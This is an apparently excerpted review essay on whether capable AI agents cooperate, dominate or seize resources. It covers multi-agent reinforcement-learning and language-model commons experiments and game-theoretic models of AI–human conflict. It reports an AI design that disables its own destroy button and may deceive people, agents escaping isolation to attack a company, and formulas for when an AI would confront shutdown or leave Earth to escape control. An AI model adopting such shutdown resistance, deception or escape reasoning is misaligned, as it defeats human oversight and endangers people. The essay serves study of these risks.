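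The AI would also sometimes ask people to confirm a command. In one model, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the AI obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they meant is 89%. Asking once for confirmation raises it to 96%, and asking again would lower it slightly because of the delay. The AI would make binding promises about its behaviour, since people can plan better if they know how it will react. It would usually divide resources equally.

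The AI would be less willing to let people switch it off. In the model, it controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. It usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or believes they would lose too much power while it is paused. If the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100 and its discount factor is 0.99, it will keep the pause button working only if it expects the person to press the button in fewer than about one in 11 steps.

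This looks like domination for the sake of expansion. The AI takes away people's power over it because it expects its help to give them more power overall. If it overestimates how useful it is, it may prevent them from correcting the mistake.

The AI could also gain power without trying to. If it does research and shares all its findings, some may be useful only to the AI because people can't understand them. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem when people are gaining power too. Their formula measures only the absolute power of humans, so it would not reflect the fall in humanity's share of power if AI agents settled the galaxy, as in Bales's example.

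More worryingly, the AI might deceive people about each other. If everyone would achieve more of their goals by cooperating but each expects the others not to, the AI could increase human power by giving them false expectations. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such deception to the objective.

The 2025 version was tested in a grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door separated the human from its goal, a green square. The robot didn't know which square was the goal, so it treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the human's way.

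Neither AI had been given the human's goal. The AI in the maze pursued goals of its own and gained from being able to trap the human in a corridor, while the robot in the room with the door gave the human more places to go because its only objective was the human's power. But this robot had nothing to gain from keeping the human locked up, so we can't tell from this experiment how it would treat people whose resources it needed for something else.

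### What remains untested

The experiment had only one human, so the formula for combining different people's power did not affect the result. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and its derivations use very small models with one or two people. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger environments, and they say the approach needs tests with real people and independent attempts to make it fail.

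Tests could check whether the AI comes to believe whatever makes its work look successful. It relies on a model of the world and of human behaviour, and if that model overestimates what people can achieve, the AI will wrongly conclude that it has empowered them.

Another difficulty is that measured power depends on how the possible goals are listed. The formula adds up a person's chances of achieving each goal, so splitting one goal into ten slightly different ones can change how much power the person seems to have. Thorstad's Dreamland raised a similar problem for counting states. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list, but the result would still depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

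People might also become so dependent on the AI that they would be helpless without it. If the AI assumed that at every step it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people, it would have a reason to leave them able to manage alone. Designers could also use human power as a limit, letting the AI work for a particular person or company but forbidding it from doing anything that reduces people's combined power in the long run.

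Heitzig and Potham have not yet studied how people affect each other's power. Some people might use the options an AI gives them to dominate others. Because the formula gives most weight to the weakest people, the AI would have a reason to prevent this, but only if it could predict how people will use their power against each other.

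## Do more capable artificial agents cooperate more or less in experiments?

Harris and Suo's grid experiments measured how much POWER each position gave an agent, in a world that neither agent could enlarge. Other researchers have built games in which agents can use up a shared resource, protect it or add to it, and have compared weaker agents with stronger ones. The stronger agents cooperated more, less or about the same, depending on the game and the kind of capability.

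### Two games in which capacity had opposite effects

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to play two simple video games. The agents used reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually coming to prefer those that brought more reward. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its surroundings.

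In the game Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. The players can also fire a beam, and a player who is hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when hits removed the rival for longer.

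In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward represents two wolves' ability to guard a carcass that a lone wolf might lose to scavengers. The agents found two ways to hunt together. They could meet first and then chase the prey, or one could find the prey and wait for the other.

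Leibo and colleagues compared agents with two levels of capacity, defined as the number of units in the hidden layers of the neural network that chose an agent's actions. The agents with larger networks were more aggressive in the game Gathering and hunted together more often in the game Wolfpack.

Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by which behaviour was harder to learn. In the gathering game this was fighting, because a player who shoots has to aim at a moving target, while one who gathers peacefully can almost ignore the other player. In the wolf game it was cooperation, because hunting as a pack requires coordinating with a partner. The larger network was better at learning these behaviours, which depended on the other player. This result could not have been predicted from the payoffs alone, because both games could have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

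The games also differ in whether the harder skill increases the total reward. Two wolves that hunt together in Wolfpack earn more in total than two that hunt alone, but shooting a rival in Gathering doesn't make apples grow faster. Agents with more capacity therefore used it to enlarge the total in Wolfpack and to take a larger share in Gathering.

More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, cooperated less in both games. In Gathering this is probably because a shot brings a reward only later, when the shooter has the apples to itself. Patience also encouraged conflict in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's example of a war that ends a rivalry. But when apples in Gathering were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to fight, since one agent couldn't have collected them all.

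Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience cooperated more in both games. They had seen more of the other agent's behaviour, which helped them predict its moves, so they were better at dodging the beam in Gathering and coordinating in Wolfpack. Better dodging made attacks less worthwhile.

These agents received no written instructions and had never seen human behaviour, so the results come from the rewards and what each network could learn, rather than from prompt wording or imitation of people. But the networks were tiny, and comparing two sizes can't show whether the trend would continue in much larger ones.

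### Learning to keep others out

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave agents a resource that they could destroy. Twelve agents share a field of apples, and an apple grows back only if others remain nearby. It returns after about ten steps on average if at least five apples are nearby, and after about a hundred if there are only one or two. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the field for 25 steps.

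The agents became more capable through training, but the group's results didn't steadily improve. At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. They then learned to head for the apples, and after about 900 rounds they harvested so well that they stripped the field halfway through each round. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random.

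After about 1,500 rounds, the harvest began to recover, and it eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other, first when apples were scarce and later even when they weren't. With several agents out of the game at any time, the rest took apples slowly enough for the field to grow back. In a version without the beam, the agents used up the apples much more often. Here domination made the shared system more productive, although no agent was trying to conserve it.

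Perolat and colleagues also tried giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to guard a small territory and harvest it without using it up, and it collected more than the others, which stripped the rest of the field. Like Olson's stationary bandit, it could leave some apples for later because nobody else would take them. But unlike Olson's subjects, who keep part of what the ruler's territory produces, the excluded agents got none of the apples from the guarded territory.

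When all twelve agents had the beam, inequality depended on the map. If walls left each area with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance took most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one area was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. On maps that were harder to defend, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

By the end of training, an agent did better by shooting, whatever the others did. Yet the group collected the most when seven of its members did not shoot. Excluding some agents helped preserve the apples, but the agents' incentives led to more exclusion than was good for the group.

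### A lake shared by language models

Large language models (LLMs), by contrast, have already learned from human writing about fishing quotas, game theory and morality before an experiment begins, and their developers have trained them further to be helpful. They can also exchange messages and explain their choices.

Research on how artificial agents share resources usually starts with GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, then learns what the others took and can talk with them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the fish population never recovers.

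The agents can take 50 tons a month between them without reducing the stock, which comes to 600 tons in a year. If they take 60 instead, a fifth more, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After the next catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month they take the last 40. Their total catch for the year is then 160 tons instead of 600.

Piatti and colleagues ran each of fifteen models five times in each of three scenarios, including a pasture and a polluted river. More capable models did better. GPT-4o kept the resource alive for all twelve months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the smaller models never kept it alive that long, and several destroyed it in the first month.

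The weaker models seem to have failed mostly because they didn't foresee the results of their own catches. Survival improved when the prompt told agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents also sustained the resource for longer (a correlation of 0.83). Agents overused the resource more when they couldn't talk to each other.

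In GovSim, the better models of 2024 were less likely to destroy something they all needed. This didn't require generosity, because an agent that cares only about its own catch over the year also loses if the lake's fish die out. The game also doesn't test whether agents would expand a shared resource, because no agent can add fish or enlarge the lake.

Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer prompted to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, survival fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they had no way to punish it or keep it out.

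### What reasoning does to generosity

Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Two studies from 2025 found that these models often contribute less in GovSim-like games, although they are better at mathematics and planning.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public-goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a project, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four. Each contribution therefore gives every player 50 points, so the group gains 100 points overall but the contributor loses 50.

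Li and Shirado ran each model 100 times. They also used a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can give away 100 points so that the partner receives 200.

| Model without and with reasoning | Contributed in the public-goods game | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% |
| DeepSeek: V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
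| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% |

The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, because their developers also trained some of them differently. Another test avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its contribution rate fell from 96% when it answered directly to 33% when it wrote fifteen steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect.

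o1 was also less willing to enforce cooperation. When another player took points from a passive victim, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. In the DeepSeek and Claude families, though, reasoning made punishment more common in some games and less common in others.

Groups then played the public-goods game for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, the reasoning model o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed. But the more o1 agents a group contained, the less the group earned in total. GPT-4o agents also gradually stopped contributing when grouped with o1, which reduced o1's advantage over them.

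This wasn't necessarily greed. In a single anonymous round, keeping the points is the best choice for a player who wants as many as possible for itself. The prompt gave no goal and said that the best strategy and any future interaction were uncertain, so the models had to choose their own goal. In one trial, GPT-4o listed "ensure self-interest" as a reasoning step without being asked to. Even in the ten-round game, the models didn't know in advance that there would be more rounds.

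The Claude results suggest that reasoning need not have this effect, since extended thinking reduced contributions by only six percentage points. Li and Shirado think that training on human feedback made the models generous to begin with. They also speculate that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from constant-sum games like poker, but they have no direct evidence for this.

### Paying to reward or punish

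In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave the players a way to enforce contributions. Seven copies of one model play for fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and chooses between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that doesn't. Contributions to a group's project grow by 60%, and the group's members share the total equally. If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

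Agents in the group with sanctions can spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives another agent one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes away three. An agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished anyone, and 40 if nobody contributed.

Most models played five times. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with this design. The other three non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. Among the reasoning models, all from OpenAI, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. The o1-mini model gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices, while none of the non-reasoning models ever gave so few.

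In the same data, however, one model contributed more when it reasoned more. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Yet its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0. With more effort it also used more punishments relative to rewards, and each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. At the highest setting, the agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at that setting, and only one of o1-preview, so these figures are uncertain.

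Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the people in the earlier experiment did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so a group can give many rewards without reducing its total. But rewards may not restrain a determined free rider. Every agent in a run was also a copy of the same model, so the experiment didn't test generous models alongside selfish ones.

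As in Li and Shirado's experiments, the prompts didn't give the agents a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules and tried a story-like prompt with Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, and the difference between the two models remained. So the wording of one prompt doesn't explain the result, but differences in training could.

### When helping costs nothing

A model may keep its tokens in a public-goods game because it is selfish or because it interprets the task as requiring that. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this ambiguity in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by telling ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue and letting them help each other without giving anything up.

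Each agent has tasks that require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. It can ask for them, and the holder can send a copy and still keep its own. Sharing can keep increasing the group's output, while the sender neither gains nor loses anything. A simple program that asks for everything, shares everything and submits every finished task completes about 204 tasks in twenty rounds.

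Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each. They then automated either the requests or the sharing, to see whether a group failed because its members didn't share or because they couldn't do the work. The next table gives five of the models' scores as a percentage of the simple program's score.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests: agents only have to share | Automatic sharing: agents only have to ask and submit |
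|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 was perfectly able to do the work when information arrived automatically, but it often failed to pass information on. GPT-4.1 mini did badly at both. General capability, measured by how people rate the models' answers, had almost no correlation with success in the normal game (0.16). With only eight models, this can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

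Reasoning can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and did best. A small payment for sharing helped models that had withheld information. Hiding how many tasks the others had completed also helped some models, which suggests that they had been competing. But some stronger models did worse without that information because they had used it to coordinate.

The test of sharing may partly measure skill as well as willingness. In the normal game, o3-mini sent accurate information in response to 95% of requests, and its group scored 50%. With automatic requests, its group scored only 17%, perhaps partly because o3-mini handled a large number of requests badly.

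### Developers, memory and circumstances

Larger comparisons also suggest that training matters more than capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models. They played competitive games in much the same way, but their rates of cooperation differed by a factor of up to 48. The company that made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. The study can't show which part of a company's training was responsible. It also doesn't test the argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) that AI trained alone is unlikely to cooperate.

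A longer memory, normally considered an improvement, can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it was given one past round, and 25% when it was given eighty. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated every time in both cases. These models answered without reasoning first, so long deliberation didn't cause the decline in GPT-OSS-20B.

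*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes that tests should specify the circumstances and not treat cooperation as a fixed trait of a model. The results for o3-mini fit this well. It contributed about half of its tokens in one game, answered nearly every request in another, and failed at sharing when the requests came automatically.

### A king among equals

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one of four agents more power than the rest, unlike the language-model experiments above. The agents share a pool of $120. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit as everyone else. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a further version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool.

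Borah tested eleven models, with five runs in each condition. The table shows how often the pool survived all twelve rounds for six of the models.

| Model | All equal | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
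| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these models sustained the shared pool when their rights were equal, so the models of 2025 and 2026 can pass something close to the original GovSim test. Some failed when one agent had a right to take more than the others. More capable models were not consistently better rulers, since GPT-5 failed in every run with a king and the older GPT-4o failed in none.

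The kings who destroyed the pool also did badly for themselves. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the others take nothing, a king who seizes all $120 at once earns 40 and ends the game, while a king who also takes nothing earns 30 a round, or 360 over the game.

Borah's totals show the same thing. With a GPT-5 king, the four agents earned a combined average of 185, whereas a single GPT-5 agent earned about 231 when everyone was equal. Even if the king had taken all the group's earnings, it would have had less than it earned as an equal. The same is true of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. These kings gained relative power but lost absolute power, probably more through poor foresight than a considered preference for being ahead.

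A smarter king would wait before taking a large share. In the runs Borah shows in which GPT-4o and o3 sustained the pool to the end, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when no later rounds depended on the pool. Better planning therefore helped the other members only in the first eleven of the twelve rounds.

Borah gave the agents no names, ages or personalities, to avoid stereotypes, but words like "king" and "peasant" may still have suggested roles to them. Leaders may also behave differently if the other agents choose them, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that elected leaders can improve how a group deliberates.

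### Voting to remove a member

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a GovSim fishery write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can limit catches, fine or exile members, or move fish among their accounts and a common treasury. An agent that can't get seven fish a round from its catch or savings starves and leaves for good.

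Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five times in each condition. When the lake could feed everyone, laws raised the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

In the harshest condition, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. The agents couldn't expand the lake, so they had to save in advance, remove someone or let someone starve.

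| Shrinking lake | Lasted twelve rounds without starvation | Average number of members left |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0% | 0.45 |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| One member can pass laws alone | 15% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote, with 100 fish in the treasury | 27.5% | 1.40 |

Groups survived at the same rate whether the agents had greater capability through extended reasoning or greater resources through a full treasury. All eleven successful runs with reasoning involved removing members, because the agents proposed more exiles and approved more of them. By contrast, the group kept all five members in ten of the eleven successful runs with a treasury, because the agents passed laws to share the stored fish.

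Reasoning raised a group's chance of surviving here, whereas it had lowered contributions in the public-goods games. The difference may be that a member who restrains the group's demand on the shrinking lake also protects its own supply. Better survival doesn't simply mean more cooperation, though, because Rehm's measure counts a starved member as a failure but not an exiled one.

The agents also favored themselves. In seven of the eight models, an agent was more likely to vote for a law it had proposed if the law would remove another member rather than the agent itself. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when the law named another member and 3% of the time when it named the agent that proposed it.

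How Rehm presented a law often mattered more than what the law did. In a controlled test, agents approved a law 8% of the time when the preview named the member it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the same law postponed the removal until a later crisis. Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise an agent's willingness to remove itself from 2.5% to 91%. Because these effects are so large, a result from one prompt is weak evidence of whether a model has a settled tendency to exclude others.

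None of these experiments used the strongest models of autumn 2026, and their agents could make only the moves the researchers gave them. In a July 2026 test of hacking skills, by contrast, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated built an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026), so the attack is weak evidence that they wanted power for its own sake.

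## Would a much more capable AI still gain from sharing a system with humans?

In Borah's and Rehm's experiments, agents that ruined the shared resource usually ruined themselves too. A much more capable AI might avoid this if it could do most of what others now do for it. Even if it still gained from a larger shared system, that system would not have to include people. Similarly, car makers greatly expanded transport in the twentieth century, but working horses mostly disappeared.

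### Does power come from the agent or its society?

Arguments about AI takeover often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists don't run the world, and Patel argues that people become powerful mainly because many others trust them and accept their authority.

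Patel adds that intelligence benefits a society more reliably than it benefits the person who has it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

If he is right, an AI that cut itself off from society would lose much of its power. But his evidence compares people with each other, and an AI could differ from people far more than people differ from one another. In a reply to the essay, a reader points out that one AI can run as thousands of copies. The copies would still need mines, factories and electricity, which people mostly run today. But if they shared the same goals, they could supply each other with the specialists and workers that a person has to find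 among strangers, so the society an AI needs may not have to include humans.

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) measures capability by "power-intelligence", which is an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. The paper also examines whether agents compete with, depend on or complement each other. It calls an AI dangerous if the AI has both high power-intelligence and relationships that might reward it for harming others. The same AI could therefore be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Greater capability could also change those relationships, since an AI that learns to repair its own machines no longer depends on human technicians.

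### What is a slower worker worth?

The main economic reason to expect a capable AI to trade with people is comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, provided they differ in what they give up to produce each good.

In a made-up example, an AI can make 100 units of zinc or 100 chips an hour, and a person can make 5 units of zinc or 1 chip. To make a unit of zinc, the AI gives up one chip, while the person gives up only a fifth of a chip. If they trade at half a chip per unit, the person gets 2.5 chips for an hour's zinc, more than the 1 chip they could have made. The AI would have given up 5 chips to make that zinc itself, so it gains 2.5 chips for every hour the person works.

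The AI could also take the land and energy that keep the person alive. Suppose these resources would let the AI produce an extra 2% of its hourly output for each hour the person would have worked. The next table keeps the price of zinc at half a chip and leaves out the cost of taking the resources.

| What the AI can make in an hour | Its gain from trade | Its gain from taking the resources |
|---|---|---|
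| 100 zinc or 100 chips | 2.5 chips | 2 chips |
| 1,000 zinc or 1,000 chips | 2.5 chips | 20 chips |
| 100 zinc or 1,000 chips | 47.5 chips | 20 chips |

An AI that becomes ten times better at everything gains no more from trade than before, because it still gives up one chip for each unit of zinc it makes. But it can now do ten times as much with the person's land and energy, so taking them becomes more attractive relative to trade. Uneven progress favours trade instead. If the AI improves only at making chips, it gives up more chips for each unit of zinc it makes, so it gains more by trading with the person for zinc.

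The result in the second row would reverse only if the AI lost more than 17.5 chips by taking the land for each hour of work it gave up. A single fight may not lose it that much, since the AI can spread the loss over all the years it holds the land. Thompson's taxing ruler faces a similar choice once it can replace its subjects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, raises this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He points out that comparative advantage didn't stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land, because the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. It didn't save horses from the glue factory either, an example that *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses. A horse could still pull a cart after cars arrived, but its work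 was often no longer worth the cost of its feed and stable.

Yudkowsky also argues against the hope that an AI with the whole solar system to use would leave Earth alone. Such an AI would give up only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't give. This shows that the small size of a sacrifice is not in itself a reason to make it. But when the sacrifice is this small, an AI would need to care only very slightly about people, or see only a very small risk in fighting them, to leave Earth its sunlight.

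In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argues that if AIs are perfect substitutes for people and need fewer physical resources, it makes more sense to use those resources to produce more AI labour. Another replies that perfect substitution is "a very big if", because an AI can be better at a narrowly defined job without being a perfect substitute. For example, people still pay to watch human chess players even though computers play better. But most of the demand for human performers comes from other humans, who need an income to pay them.

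Property rights would protect some people more than others. In the second row of the table, a person who owned the land and energy could rent them to the AI for up to 20 chips an hour and stop working. A person who owned nothing would have to outbid the AI for land and energy while earning 2.5 chips an hour. Trade could therefore continue without any theft while many people could no longer afford a place to live.

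### A game between humanity and an AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask which laws would make peace more attractive than conflict for both humans and AIs. Under current law, companies own their AI systems and everything those systems earn. A company gets less value from an AI that shares 40% of its goals than from one that shares 80%, so it has good reason to switch off or retrain the first AI, and that AI has good reason to resist.

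Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humanity and an AI, in which attacking means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other side.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI would hardly help, because it already expects humans to switch it off.

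Giving the AI only a right not to be switched off would not reliably help either. In one version, humans keep exploiting the AI's work but leave it with 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack is worth. The AI accepts because it would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work. The AI would still need at least 1,000, which would leave humans with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone.

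Such a right transfers value from humans to the AI, so the AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right for long. If humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they might attack while they still could. The same commitment problem arises between declining and rising states.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. In their example of an ordinary sale, the seller values an item at 1 and the buyer values it at 6. If they trade at a price of 3, each ends up with 3 instead of 1. Without a court, whoever cheats gets 5, so neither side trusts the other enough to trade. A court that makes the cheater pay damages and legal costs reduces the cheater's payoff to 2, so both prefer to keep the bargain.

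Salib and Goldstein rely on a very large number of small contracts between humans and AIs. Each creates some value, and together they could make continued peace worth more than victory. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side could not sue. Courts could also punish an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

Suppose future trade raises the value of peace to 6,000 for each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent still brings 5,000, so peace is now an equilibrium. So is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each side should keep the peace if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. If trade raised the value of peace to 10,000, a 17% chance would be enough.

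Greater capability can also make victory more valuable. If the AI could use human land and energy so well that victory was worth 12,000, it would attack even if peace was worth 10,000. An AI that relied on people to run its power plants would gain much less from victory, but it might rely on them less as robots improved.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which might win a conflict with humanity but might also lose. Humans can reliably control low-power AIs, while high-power AIs could reliably defeat humanity and might need nothing from it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that comparative advantage could keep even some superintelligent AIs out of the high-power group. The zinc example suggests that this requires people's work to be not only useful to the AI, but worth more to it than its net gain from taking their resources.

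They also consider the worry that AIs would use their new rights to become more powerful, and conclude that the incentive to trade makes this less dangerous than it seems. But an AI that gained a lot from trade could go from moderate to high power, and that prospect might give humans a reason to attack first.

### More than two players

Salib and Goldstein treat the AI as a single player even if it runs as millions of copies. If the copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they in effect make one decision. Treating humanity as a single player is less plausible, since companies and governments would decide separately whether to attack.

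More human players can make peace harder to keep. Suppose any of ten governments could destroy the AI, and each has a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hold back is 60%, so the AI that needs a 50% chance would keep the peace. With fifteen governments, the chance falls to 46%, and the AI would attack first. But more players can also make conflict less attractive. A government that attacked the AI might lose trade that its rivals would keep, and if the AI robbed one country, others might refuse to deal with it.

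*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computing resources they need. It argues that AIs would value this ownership as protection against each other as well as humans. Even an AI stronger than all of humanity could be weaker than another AI, so it might want courts. But AIs could set up a legal system that protected only themselves, much as ruling classes have done.

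### Leaving instead of fighting

An AI that didn't trust humans might prefer to escape their control without defeating them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that humans might shut down at any step. It can accept this risk or pay a one-time cost to remove it by confronting them. If each step is worth r to the AI, its discount factor is γ, the chance of a shutdown is p and confrontation costs C, a simple version of the comparison is:

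value of complying = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of confronting = r / (1 − γ) − C

With r at 1, γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, complying is worth about 50, and confronting is worth 100 minus its cost. The AI should therefore confront humans if doing so costs it less than about 50. With γ at 0.9, that threshold falls to about 0.8, because a less patient AI loses little from a shutdown that is probably far off.

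Saklakov then lets humans decide whether to trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would gain from fighting humans who trust it, they have no good reason to trust it, and the only equilibrium is conflict. If it would lose by fighting them, both peace and conflict are equilibria.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that this leaves out a third option. An AI could cooperate with humans while it builds industry in space, and gradually depend on them less. Machines don't need breathable air or a mild climate, and Mars has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many metals. Early on, the AI would still need precision parts from Earth, and a fight with humans would cut off that supply. Potapov thinks the project could take decades or a century.

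He doesn't put numbers on the argument, but Saklakov's comparison can illustrate it. Suppose the AI expects to be beyond human control after ten steps, and ignore what it gives up to get there. Waiting is then worth about 91, so confrontation is better only if the AI would lose less than about 9 by fighting. If it would lose between 9 and 50, the option to leave would prevent a fight.

But humans might not want to lose control of the AI. If they learned of the plan and raised the risk of a shutdown to 10% at each of those ten steps, waiting would be worth only about 38. The AI would then fight if it expected to lose less than about 62 by fighting, so the plan to leave would have made conflict more likely. Potapov recognises that humans may be unable to convince the AI that they will keep cooperating, and that the AI may be unable to prove it won't exploit their trust. He also warns that space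 industry would require more autonomous AI and looser supervision.

Potapov argues that an independent AI would have less reason to fight over Earth's resources or to fear humans. It would also have less reason to trade with them, and humans would have less influence over how it treated them. He accepts that its goals would then matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's sunlight example shows that an AI could leave Earth and still endanger people by blocking their sunlight.

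### One AI or several?

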